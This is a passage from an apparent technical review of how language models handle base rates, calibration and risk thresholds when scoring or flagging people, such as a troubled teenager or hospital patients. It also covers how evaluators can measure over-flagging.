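Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, found a different problem, in the likelihood ratio itself. They tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, in 420 conversations each. They told the model that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, was told that one of the two had performed surgery, and estimated again. It also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. Vitali and Banaji could then use the model's own numbers to calculate what its second estimate should have been under Bayes' rule.

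GPT-4o and Claude both came close to the required answers, about as close as people did in an earlier study. But in 99 to 100% of trials, they put the chance of a nurse performing surgery at exactly 0%. That makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so the answer should be 100% whatever the base rate. People in the earlier study tended to allow that some nurses perform surgery. When the clue was that either a pilot or a flight attendant had spoken to air traffic control, the implied likelihood ratio was also infinite in 99% of GPT-4o's trials and 96% of Claude's.

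Treating "almost never" as "never" causes little error when both possibilities are common. Suppose that 60% of doctors and 1% of nurses perform surgery, a likelihood ratio of 60. If a person is equally likely to be either, learning that they perform surgery raises the probability that they are a doctor to 98%, so an answer of 100% is nearly right. But if an indicator with the same likelihood ratio is used to predict an outcome with a base rate of 1%, the correct probability is only 38%, and a model that treated the indicator as conclusive would still answer 100%. Good performance on the doctor-nurse problem is therefore weak evidence about how these models would handle rare outcomes.

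The order of the questions also changed the answers. All 210 of Claude's answers were exactly 100% when it estimated the percentages of doctors and nurses first, but its median answer was 95% when it estimated them last. The effect was also large for GPT-4o and smaller for people. Asking for the percentages first made Claude's answers consistent with its own numbers, but those numbers included the 0%. In a risk assessment, asking a model to comment on each indicator before it gives a score might also raise the score, though this experiment did not test that.

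The "hypocrisy" in the title refers to another finding. Vitali and Banaji told the models about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and about someone who said the man was more likely to be a doctor. The models rated the speaker as unfair and inaccurate, shortly after using different base rates for men and women themselves. The charge of hypocrisy seems too strong to me for the accuracy ratings, because if nurses never perform surgery, both people are certainly doctors and the statement is false. But the fairness ratings do raise the possibility that a model sometimes avoids a base rate because it refers to a social group.

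### Moving too little and moving too much

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) found that every model they tested updated less on evidence than Bayes' rule requires (*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*). They studied base models, which only continue text, with up to about 15 billion parameters. They measured how likely each model was to produce certain words, rather than asking it to state a probability. For example, they measured how likely a model was to name William Shakespeare or Jane Austen as a favourite author, before and after a sentence about preferring "social observers". They also measured how likely the model was to produce that sentence after each name, which gives the model's own likelihood ratio.

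Across 6,460 comparisons, they plotted the actual change in log odds against the change that this ratio required. A perfect updater would have a slope of 1, but the slopes they list for ten models run from 0.30 to 0.48. The slope is roughly β, so these models under-reacted to the evidence. With an α of 1 and a β of 0.4, a flagged person in the screening example would score 2.4% instead of 8.3%.

Larger models were more consistent. The correlation between required and actual changes was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model. About a quarter of that Qwen model's changes still went in the wrong direction.

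There are two reasons for caution about the low slopes. Random error in the measured likelihood ratios would flatten the slope even for a model that updated perfectly, and the chatbots that people consult are instruction-tuned models, which may behave differently. Li and Rui suspect that instruction tuning causes judgement by resemblance. Trainers often show a model pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, which rewards attention to whatever distinguishes the two without teaching the model how common each kind is. Nobody has confirmed this, but applying Imran and colleagues' method to a base model and its instruction-tuned version would be a good start.

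In September 2026, Akke, Yang and colleagues reported the opposite error, overreaction, in five frontier models, including GPT-5.4 (*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*). The models chose batches of chemical and biological experiments, saw the results and chose again. Their beliefs swung too far and then tended to come back. Detecting this pattern does not require knowing the correct belief, because a rational agent that expected its estimate to rise would already have raised it, so the direction of its next change should be unpredictable.

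Measurement error can produce the same pattern, because a reading that is too high by chance is usually followed by a lower one. Akke and colleagues corrected for this and still found overreaction in all five models. Their result doesn't show whether the cause is an α below 1, a β above 1, or both, since either can make beliefs swing too much. The largest swing came with the first data, which seemed to replace most of the model's prior belief, and that would fit a low α.

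These two studies differ in almost every respect, so neither refutes the other. One measured word probabilities in small base models, and the other inferred the beliefs of large reasoning models from their written reasoning and choices. Even for a single model, the result can depend on how beliefs are measured. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that, early in a game, beliefs read from a model's internal activity followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the beliefs the model stated. The strength of the evidence may matter too. Akke and colleagues cite an experiment with drawn cards in which language models, like people, overreacted to weak signals, and the teenager's indicators are weak in the same sense.

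### Other explanations for a score that is too high

If a model gives the teenager an 80% chance of using drugs, base-rate neglect is only one possible reason. The model might use the wrong base rate, assume that he comes from a clinic, or raise the score because it weights missed cases more heavily than false alarms.

There is good evidence that a model can start from the wrong base rate. When Li and Rui asked GPT-4o separately for the share of graduate students in Adam's field, it answered 2% to 4%, but it used figures between 10% and 30% when working out Adam's probability. Replacing 3% with 20% multiplies the prior odds by about eight. If a model used 20% for adolescent suicide attempts, where the base rate is 2.9%, indicators with a combined likelihood ratio of 3 would give a score of 43% instead of 8%. An evaluator who assumed that the model had used 2.9% would calculate an α of about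 0.4, even though the model had applied Bayes' rule correctly to the wrong base rate.

*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) looks more broadly at the base rates that models imply. Keough had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7 complete a depression questionnaire, scored from 0 to 24, as people of a given race, gender identity, income and relationship status. The descriptions mentioned no symptoms, and he asked the models to answer based on how common symptoms are in each group. Of the 28,800 simulated people, 18.2% reached the treatment threshold, compared with 7.5% of US adults.

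That comparison exaggerates the gap, because half of the personas were transgender and their mix of incomes did not match the population. In a fairer comparison without the transgender personas, Keough found that average scores were still 2.8 to 5.5 points above those of the corresponding real groups, which averaged only about 2 to 4 points. Depression has become more common since his survey data were collected, but using newer data narrowed the gaps by only about a point.

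The models may have used too high a base rate for the general population, or they may have been simulating patients. Keough's design partly separates these possibilities. One version of the prompt resembled a clinician's intake record, and the other was a person's description of themselves. Scores were too high in both, so the clinical wording can't be the whole explanation. But the models had to answer psychiatric questionnaires in both versions, and that alone could suggest a patient. The only comparison group that scored higher than the simulated people was people entering treatment who had been selected for severe symptoms. The simulated population therefore fell between the general public and severely ill patients.

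A model that assumes a clinical population, and so starts above the general base rate, may be making a sensible inference from the fact that someone asked. People who ask whether a particular boy uses drugs usually have a reason, and that reason is evidence. The assumption becomes an error if the prompt says the boy was selected at random, or if the model counts the same evidence twice, once in its starting estimate and again when it reads his indicators.

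Caution is the explanation with the least direct evidence. The harm of missing a case might lead a model to raise its probability estimate instead of lowering its threshold for labeling someone high-risk, but none of the experiments in this section tested that. Caution can't be necessary for inflated scores, because Keough found them for simulated people, where a missed case would leave no real person without help. Caution also does not obviously explain why one set of 14,400 simulations in his study included no severe cases and produced scores clustered in a narrow band. A tendency towards moderate answers would produce this pattern, and it would raise the average of a group whose true scores are mostly near zero.

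Jason's case rules out all three alternatives. Li and Rui stated the base rate, said that they had drawn the description at random from the 100 professors, and asked about an outcome that harms nobody. Neglect is therefore the best explanation for the models' error on that task. With an unstructured question about a troubled teenager, any of the alternatives could contribute to the error as well.

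### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A researcher could separate these explanations by changing one part of the teenager's case at a time. Suppose the combined likelihood ratio of his indicators, estimated from survey data, is 3. With a base rate of 15.1%, the correct score is then 35%. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only source of error.

| Explanation | No population stated | Random selection from all adolescents stated | Base rate of 15.1% also stated | Stated base rate changed to 50% | False alarms described as worse than missed cases |
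|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong base rate recalled | Too high | Too high | Correct | Correct (75%) | No change |
| Clinical population assumed | Too high | Correct | Correct | Correct (75%) | No change |
| Base-rate neglect | Too high | Too high | Too high | Correct (75%) | No change |
| Overreaction | Too high | Too high | Too high | Too high | No change |
| Caution | Too high | Too high | Too high | Too high | Score falls |

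The 50% condition separates neglect from overreaction because α has no effect at even odds. A description of a boy with good grades and attentive parents would be a second test for caution, since overreaction would make his score too low and caution would keep it too high. The researcher could also replace drug use with a harmless activity that is equally common and well predicted, such as playing in a school band. Caution should then disappear, but the other errors could remain.

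Each condition needs its own conversation because Vitali and Banaji found order effects. It also needs many repetitions, because in Keough's audit about a third of the simulated patients changed severity category when the same model answered the same prompt again. Real models may combine several of these errors, in which case the size of the change between conditions would be more informative than whether a score is too high.

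## How indicators become a confident score or label

A user who asks about the teenager may receive a number, a phrase such as "high risk", or a yes. To produce that answer, someone has to write the facts as text, ask the model a question, and turn its reply into a score or flag. Each step can add confidence that the facts don't support, even if the model weighs the base rate and the indicators correctly.

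### From a record to a score

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) introduces folktexts, a software package that carries out these steps on US census records. Each prompt has three parts. The first specifies the population, here US residents surveyed in 2018, because a score can't in general be calibrated for several populations at once. The second lists facts about one person in short sentences, such as "The individual's age is: 42 years old." The third is a question with two possible answers, labelled A and B.

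The software can then obtain a score in two ways. One uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next word before it writes one. Suppose the question is whether the teenager uses drugs, with A for yes and B for no, and the model gives A a probability of 0.72, B 0.08 and all other words 0.20. His answer-word score is:

P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) = 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90

Models often favour an option because of its letter or position, so Cruz and colleagues asked each question with the answers in both orders and averaged the scores.

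The other way is to ask the model for a probability between 0 and 1 and read the number it writes. Chatbot users can get only this kind of score, because they don't see the word probabilities.

### Seventeen models and 160,000 census records

Cruz and colleagues tested models that were current in 2024, so their results are dated, but they remain a detailed comparison of the two kinds of score. In the main task, models predicted whether a working person earned more than $50,000 a year from ten facts, including age, schooling, occupation and weekly hours. The test set had 160,000 people, 37% of whom earned more than that. The seventeen models were eight base models, their eight instruction-tuned versions, and GPT-4o mini, a small tuned model from OpenAI.

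Their main measure was expected calibration error. To calculate it, an evaluator sorts people into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of people with the outcome, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more people. The table compares some of the results with those of a conventional classifier trained on 1.5 million other census records.

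| Model | Calibration error, answer words | Calibration error, stated number | AUC, answer words | AUC, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, tuned | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 7B, tuned | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
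| Conventional classifier | 0.00 | n/a | 0.90 | n/a |

The models ranked people fairly well, but their answer-word scores were badly calibrated. Base models gave nearly everyone a score around 0.5, while tuned models often gave scores near 0 or 1. Tuning made calibration worse in six of the eight pairs of base and tuned models.

Llama 3 70B shows the change most clearly. Its AUC was 0.86 and about 70% of its answers were correct both before and after tuning. But its average confidence in the answer it preferred rose from about 63% to about 91%, so it went from underconfident by 0.07 to overconfident by 0.22. In an extreme case, the tuned Gemma 7B predicted a high income for everybody, so only 37% of its answers were correct, yet its AUC was still 0.84.

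Cruz and colleagues also varied how many facts the models received. They first gave Mixtral 8x7B only a person's place of birth and race, both weak indicators of income, and then added two facts at a time until it had all ten. The base and tuned versions both gave less confident scores when they had fewer facts, as they should. But the standard deviation of the scores was only 0.02 to 0.06 for the base model, compared with 0.16 to 0.41 for the tuned one. The conventional classifier had all ten facts and almost perfect calibration, and its error implies that its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32. The tuned model's scores were therefore, at their most spread out, further apart than even all ten facts could justify.

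Asking for a number improved calibration on the income task in eight of the nine tuned models. GPT-4o mini improved most in relative terms, with its calibration error falling from 0.24 to 0.05, while Llama 3 70B barely improved. The answers included only a few different numbers, so many people had tied scores, which may explain why AUC fell slightly.

GPT-4o mini's 0.05 was also its best result. On four other census tasks, its calibration error with stated numbers ranged from 0.10 for public health insurance coverage to 0.23 for employment. Llama 3 70B's error on employment fell from 0.17 to 0.05. A model's calibration on one outcome therefore doesn't reliably predict its calibration on another.

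### Why the next word's probability is not the outcome's

An answer-word score measures how likely the model is to write "yes", which is different from how likely the boy is to use drugs. Suppose his true probability is 35%. The best single answer to "Does he use drugs?" is then "no", both for him and for every other boy who fits the same description. A model that has learned to give the best answer should put nearly all its probability on "no", so its score would be close to 0 instead of 0.35. This habit does no harm on exam questions, because they have one right answer. Cruz and colleagues point out that tests of factual knowledge therefore can't reveal the problem.

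This explanation fits the extreme scores of tuned models but doesn't explain over-flagging. If a model always favored the more likely answer, its scores would be too low for most rare outcomes. Something else must make it favor "yes" when it over-flags, such as a base rate that is too high or the wording of the question.

Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, found answer-word scores that hardly varied. They gave two tuned models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients and asked whether each patient had sepsis, an arrhythmia or heart failure. Physicians who reviewed the charts had found these conditions in 43%, 16% and 11% of the patients. But every answer-word score fell between 0.323 and 0.337, and the average AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. Raising the threshold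 from 0.30 to 0.35 would have changed the result from flagging every patient for all three conditions to flagging nobody.

The calibration errors in that study were about 0.07 for sepsis and 0.2 for the other two conditions. They mostly reflect the distance between a constant score of 0.33 and each condition's base rate. The error for sepsis was smaller mainly because its base rate happened to be closer to 0.33, so it isn't evidence that the models were better at assessing sepsis risk.

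Stated probabilities were no better at ranking these patients, with an average AUC of 0.51, and were often worse calibrated. For heart failure, Llama 3 70B had a calibration error of 0.77. Since the base rate was 11%, its stated probabilities averaged close to 90%. When Gao and colleagues added the patient's sex to the description, the error fell to 0.01. A patient's sex can't justify such a large change in the probability of heart failure, so the model was probably reacting to the form of the prompt.

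*Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues) compares what ten open models available in late 2025 can calculate with what they write. One prompt gives the rates of burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff who work in surgical wards and among those who don't. It then introduces Sam, a healthcare worker whose ward is unknown and who, from these figures, has a 15% chance of burnout and an 11% chance of anxiety. In a multiple-choice question, Llama 3.3 70B gave the correct figure for anxiety a probability of 99.96%. But when completing a sentence about what Sam was "most likely to suffer from", it gave "anxiety" a probability of 99%, although burnout was more likely.

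The model confidently completed the sentence with the wrong condition. Confidence would have been reasonable for the right one, since the task was to name the single most likely condition. The model then wrote a justification that gave the correct rates for both conditions but still concluded that anxiety was more common. Most of the ten models showed the same gap between multiple-choice answers and completions on this kind of problem. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports a similar mismatch for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, whose word probabilities didn't reliably match the true probabilities of chance events such as coin flips.

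### What newer models do

Instruction tuning still harms calibration in more recent open models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on multiple-choice knowledge questions. Tuning increased the calibration error of the answer-word scores by 0.13 on average, and presenting the question in the usual chat format added another 0.03. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) also found that tuning tends to disrupt calibration.

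Unlike Cruz and colleagues, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated percentages didn't solve the problem. The tuned Qwen3 30B had a calibration error of 0.68 when it stated its confidence in each option separately. Since only one option in four is correct, a model that was about 93% sure of every option would have an error of that size. However, Cruz and colleagues used census questions, whose answers are uncertain even to someone who knows the statistics perfectly, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used knowledge questions, which have definite answers.

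Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models' stated confidence in an answer was 18 percentage points higher on average when the conversation presented the answer as the model's own than when it came from the user. A user who gets the label "high risk" from a model and then asks how sure it is may therefore receive an inflated figure, though none of the experiment's questions were about people.

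Calibration shows signs of improvement. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that tuned models mostly repeated a few high confidence scores on science questions, whether or not their answers were right. Reasoning models did slightly better, especially OpenAI's gpt-oss family. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated success rates on cybersecurity benchmarks with calibration errors of only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. Each estimate averaged five simulated experts' answers, and the test held back one result at a time. A more recent model, GPT-6-Luna, had a calibration error of 0.10 on a content-moderation task in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026).

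These newer results concern facts, benchmarks and online content, so they don't show how well current models would score a teenager. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) examined outcomes recorded in datasets and found that scores were often too high, or too low, across the whole range, which is a different error from the one in the census study.

### What more detail does

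Adding facts to a description should make a model more confident only to the extent that the facts are informative. In the census study the extra facts were useful, since AUC rose with each additional pair in almost every model. The calibration of tuned models did not consistently improve or worsen.

In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) found a case where extra detail in the prompt mostly added confidence. They used records of ten students who thought aloud while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. For each of 630 steps, GPT-4.1 estimated the probability that the student would get the next step right. One prompt contained only the student's latest remark, and a longer one added the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback.

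| GPT-4.1's estimates | Short prompt | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of success | 0.688 | 0.832 |
| Overestimate | 0.325 | 0.468 |
| AUC | 0.528 | 0.572 |

The students got about 36% of the steps right. The longer prompt made the overestimate much worse and barely improved discrimination. WizardLM-2, a small open model, also overestimated success, and its stated probabilities rose further with the longer prompt.

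The same estimates overstated students' chances of success. The average estimated risk of failure was 31% with the short prompt and 17% with the longer one, when the true rate was 64%. A school that used these estimates to find struggling students would have flagged too few. Caution about missing a struggling student can't explain the error, because it would raise the risk estimates. Borchers and colleagues suggest that models learn mainly from polished expert solutions, and so expect students to succeed.

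The study covered only ten students and one subject, so it can't establish a general rule about longer prompts. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that additional context made models more likely to give the maximum confidence rating on reasoning problems. But in *GreekMMLU* (2026), a set of exam questions in Greek, confidence had almost no correlation with question length. So length alone probably isn't the cause. The effect may depend on whether the added text makes one answer seem more natural. A long, coherent account of the teenager's troubles could have that effect even if it contained little new evidence, but neither paper tested descriptions of people.

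### When words replace numbers

Many answers contain no number, only a word such as "likely" or "rare". In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker asked four chatbots what percentages such words mean when used to describe medical risks. They tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in March 2025. The table compares the chatbots' answers with those of people in earlier studies and with European Commission guidance for describing the side effects of medicines.

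| Word | European Commission | People, average | Four models, average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10% | 4.2% | 1.6%, 6.0% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 18% | 12% | 9.5%, 15% |
| Common | 1–10% | 59% | 36% | 17%, 66% |
| Possible | none | 43% | 30% | 14%, 56% |
| Likely | none | 72% | 69% | 67%, 74% |

The models' interpretations were closer to ordinary people's than to the guidance. Vanderbilt Health, where two of the researchers work, noted in a January 2026 report on the study that the US defines a rare disease as one affecting fewer than about 1 person in 1,650, which is also far stricter than the models' 4%.

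Such differences can distort a judgement before the model uses any evidence about the person. Suppose a prompt calls an outcome "common" in the European Commission's sense, and the true base rate is 5%, but the model treats "common" as 36%. Its prior odds are then about eleven times too high.

The meaning of these expressions also varies in newer models. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put numbers on eleven expressions without any medical context. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but generally gave somewhat higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at 37%. In the medical study, models gave "possible" a lower number than people did, so context evidently affects the number.

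Errors also arise in the other direction, when a model turns a number into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on sets of simulated risk estimates for events such as floods and cancer. The models chose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", to describe each set. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for using stronger phrases for higher probabilities, and its choices were within 0.08 of expert usage on average. Most of the others missed by 0.24 to 0.41. All nine tended to overstate the likelihood, though GPT-5.4 did so by only 0.01. Telling the models the underlying probability did not help, which suggests that the errors came from choosing the words and not just from reading the numbers.

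A model's expressions of its own certainty can be even harder to interpret. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists the phrases GPT-4o used on a set of science questions, with the average probability for each. The average was 1.00 for "pretty sure", 0.71 for "I think" and only 0.68 for "almost certain".

None of these studies included "high risk", which is also ambiguous because it can describe a relative or an absolute risk. In the earlier example with overlapping indicators, the teenager has an 8% chance of having attempted suicide in the past year. That is nearly three times the average for his age group, so a clinician could reasonably call it high. But a parent who hears "high risk" may think an attempt is more likely than not.

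### Deriving a threshold from costs

Whether to flag someone depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes as well as on the risk. Let p be the probability that the person has the outcome. If we flag them, we make a mistake with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false flag). If we don't, the expected cost is p × C(missed case). Flagging is better when it has the lower expected cost:

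(1 − p) × C(false flag) < p × C(missed case)

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C(false flag) / [C(false flag) + C(missed case)]

This is the earlier rule for choosing a response, written with a probability instead of odds. It depends only on how many times worse one mistake is than the other, so we don't need to measure how bad each one is on its own. The table applies the rule to the average adolescent and to the teenager with overlapping indicators.

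| Cost of a missed case, relative to a false flag | Threshold | Average adolescent, drug use (15.1%) | Teenager, drug use (35%) | Teenager, suicide attempt (8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third as high | 75% | No flag | No flag | No flag |
| Equal | 50% | No flag | No flag | No flag |
| 4 times as high | 20% | No flag | Flag | No flag |
| 10 times as high | 9.1% | Flag | Flag | No flag |
| 20 times as high | 4.8% | Flag | Flag | Flag |

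The usual default threshold of 0.5 is correct only if a false alarm and a missed case are equally bad. Missing a suicide attempt is usually far worse than asking an unnecessary question, so a much lower threshold makes sense for suicide risk. Choosing a threshold this way also assumes that scores are calibrated and that staff can respond to everyone above it.

### What a bare label hides

If a model returns only the words "high risk" for the teenager's drug use, a reader can't tell which estimate and threshold produced the label. The model may have put his risk at 35% and applied a threshold of 20%, which would be defensible. Or it may have put his risk at 80% and applied a threshold of 50%, in which case it greatly overestimated the risk, and an accurate estimate would have fallen below the threshold.

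If the model's estimate was the correct 35%, flagging him is right only if a missed case is at least 1.9 times as bad as a false flag (0.65/0.35). For the suicide attempt, at 8%, a missed case would have to be at least 11.5 times as bad. A user who thinks the ratio is lower than that should reject the label, even if the model's estimate was perfect.

A model may not use a threshold based on the harm each kind of error would do. If it must answer with one of two words and always writes the more probable one, it effectively applies a threshold of 0.5 to its answer-word score. If it instead picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities, as chatbots often do to some extent, the same boy can be labeled high-risk in one conversation and not in the next.

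*Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how arbitrary such a threshold can be. The researchers had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, read hospital discharge summaries of people with cancer and predict whether each would die within 90 days. In about 16% of the 5,666 test records, the patient died within that time. With a threshold of 0.5 on the answer-word score, the model predicted death for 69% of patients under one wording of the prompt and 36% under another, averaged over 11 types of cancer. How well the model ranked patients by risk changed much less, with average AUCs of 0.83 and 0.86.

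The threshold on the score was 0.5 under both wordings, so the 69% did not come from lowering the threshold to avoid missing deaths, as someone who saw only the labels might assume. With the second wording, the threshold that made the most predictions correct was at least 0.998 for every type of cancer. The reported averages imply that only about 29% of the patients who scored between 0.5 and that level died. A score of 0.5 therefore probably corresponded to a real risk below 29%. Flagging patients at that risk would be right if a missed death were at least two and a half times as bad as a false flag, which may be a sensible ratio, but nobody had chosen it.

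A model's labels can also disagree with its stated scores. When Borchers and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for a probability using the short prompt, a cutoff of 0.5 would have labelled about 77% of the steps as successes. When they asked it to judge correct or incorrect instead, it predicted success on 42%, much closer to the actual 36%. Applying a 0.5 cutoff to its stated probabilities would not have reproduced its labels, so asking a model for a score afterwards may not reveal how it arrived at a label.

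## How evaluators measure over-flagging

To measure over-flagging, evaluators need a model's answers about many people whose outcomes they know. They define the population and the outcome, choose a source for the true outcomes, collect the model's scores as well as its labels, compare the model with simple baselines, and report its errors at the base rate expected in use. A mistake at any step can lead them to miss over-flagging or to find it where there is none.

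### The population and the outcome

The test population should match the population the model will label. If a school plans to screen every pupil, the evaluator needs a sample drawn from all pupils, not just those already sent to a counsellor. The evaluator also needs to define the outcome and its time window, such as any illicit drug use in the past year.

National surveys deliberately over-sample some groups and give each respondent a weight, roughly the number of people that respondent represents. Wadekar and Reiter (2024), in *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data*, measured what happens when evaluators ignore these weights. They trained a conventional classifier to predict past-year illicit drug use among 38,813 respondents to the 2017 National Survey on Drug Use and Health. Its sensitivity was 71% and its specificity 76% without weights, compared with 63%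 and 81% with them. Ignoring the weights therefore overstated both the share of users the classifier caught and the share of non-users it wrongly flagged. The AUC was 0.80 either way, so it did not reveal the problem.

### The source of truth

Records of who had the outcome contain errors too, and these can bias a test in either direction.

Evaluators increasingly have a language model write the labels, for example from medical reports. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated the consequences for 10,000 patients, 10% of whom had a disease. If the labeller finds all 1,000 sick patients but also labels 10% of the 9,000 healthy ones as sick, there are 1,900 positive labels. A perfect classifier flags only the 1,000 who are sick, so it seems to flag far too few people, with an apparent sensitivity of 53%.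 With a base rate of 2%, the same labeller would make a perfect classifier look only 17% sensitive.

That result assumes the labeller and the classifier make unrelated mistakes. If the classifier wrongly flagged the same 900 healthy patients as the labeller, it would score perfectly even though 47% of its flags were false. Shared mistakes are a real possibility when one language model grades another. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), a benchmark of medical diagnosis, Feng, Lu and colleagues had three models from different companies mark where each case contained enough evidence, and kept only the cases where all three agreed. This filters out errors made by only one model, but not errors that all three share.

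Self-reports usually undercount cases. If 10% of pupils use drugs but only 6% admit it, a perfect classifier will appear to have a positive predictive value (PPV) of 60% and to flag about 1.7 times as many people as it should. Some apparent over-flagging may therefore result from under-reporting.

Arrest records miss undetected offences and include some innocent people. Pollanen also points out that re-arrest may reflect how heavily the police watch someone as well as what that person does. Suppose 10% of each of two groups offend, but police arrest 60% of the offenders in one group and 30% in the other. A correct score of 10% would then seem to overstate the risk by a factor of 1.7 in the first group and 3.3 in the second.

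Comparing a model's risk estimates with expert ratings measures its agreement with experts, not its accuracy. If clinicians overestimate the risk of suicide, a model that copies them will look well calibrated. Ratings can show whether a model behaves like a clinician, but testing for over-flagging requires data on what happened to the people rated.

The record must also stop before the outcome becomes obvious. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test for sepsis in which the patient's file already mentions antibiotics. A file that mentions the teenager's appointment at an addiction clinic would have the same flaw.

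### Scores, repeated runs and baselines

With scores, an evaluator can check calibration and try other thresholds, which is not possible with labels alone. McKinney and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold before seeing the results, testing a fixed version of the model, starting a new conversation for each case, and running each case several times.

The results mean little without a baseline. McKinney and colleagues observe that if 5% of medical notes record a condition, a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every case. Useful baselines include flagging nobody, flagging everybody, giving everyone the base rate as a score, and scoring people with a conventional statistical model that uses the same facts.

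*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) shows that a high score can be only slightly better than chance. The study tested four small open models from 2024 on financial records, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises PPV across all levels of sensitivity. When predicting which loans borrowers would repay, the models scored 0.84 to 0.88, but random ranking would score about 0.80 because borrowers repaid 80.3% of the loans. When predicting which finance workers' licences would lapse, an outcome with a base rate of 2.1%, two of the four did worse than random ranking.

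AlMarri and colleagues prefer the precision-recall area to the AUC for rare outcomes, because the AUC can look too favorable when most people do not have the outcome. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) answer this common argument by saying that the AUC correctly measures ranking, which is all it was meant to measure. They advise against the precision-recall area because it changes with the base rate and ignores people whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. The AUC seems the better choice for ranking, as long as the evaluator also reports how many flags would be right in practice.

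Conventional baselines can also be poorly calibrated. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients whose true risks were known. A standard form of logistic regression, trained on 200 patients with an outcome rate of 3%, gave scores that were much too extreme. Beating such a baseline on calibration is therefore not a demanding test for a language model.

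### Why a balanced test set misleads

Researchers often build test sets in which half the people have the outcome, which supplies plenty of cases. The table shows a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, first on a balanced set and then in a population with a base rate of 2%.

| Per 10,000 people | Half have the outcome | 2% have the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 5,000 | 200 |
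| True flags | 4,500 | 180 |
| False flags | 1,000 | 1,960 |
| Share of people flagged | 55% | 21.4% |
| PPV | 82% | 8.4% |
| Flagged people per actual case | 1.1 | 10.7 |

The classifier is the same in both columns. On the balanced set it flags about as many people as have the outcome, while in the real population it flags more than ten times as many. To convert a test result to another base rate p, an evaluator can use this formula:

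PPV = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

A balanced set also distorts any check of calibration. In the population with a 2% base rate, the correct scores are 8.4% for flagged people and 0.25% for everyone else. On the balanced set, those scores average about 5% although half the people have the outcome, so a model that used the right base rate would seem to understate risk tenfold. A model that scored the two groups 82% and 11% would look perfectly calibrated on the balanced set, but in the real population its scores would average 26%, thirteen times the true rate. A balanced test can reward base-rate neglect unless the prompt tells the model about the 50% rate.

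The conversion assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the population changes, which may not be true. A test set that pairs diagnosed patients with healthy volunteers leaves out the ambiguous people who cause most false flags, so the measured specificity will be too high. McKinney and colleagues suggest using consecutive real cases to avoid this. Calibration is at least as unstable. In Ebrahim's tests on real clinical data, no conventional or newer statistical model stayed calibrated when the outcome rate changed between populations.

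### What each measure can detect

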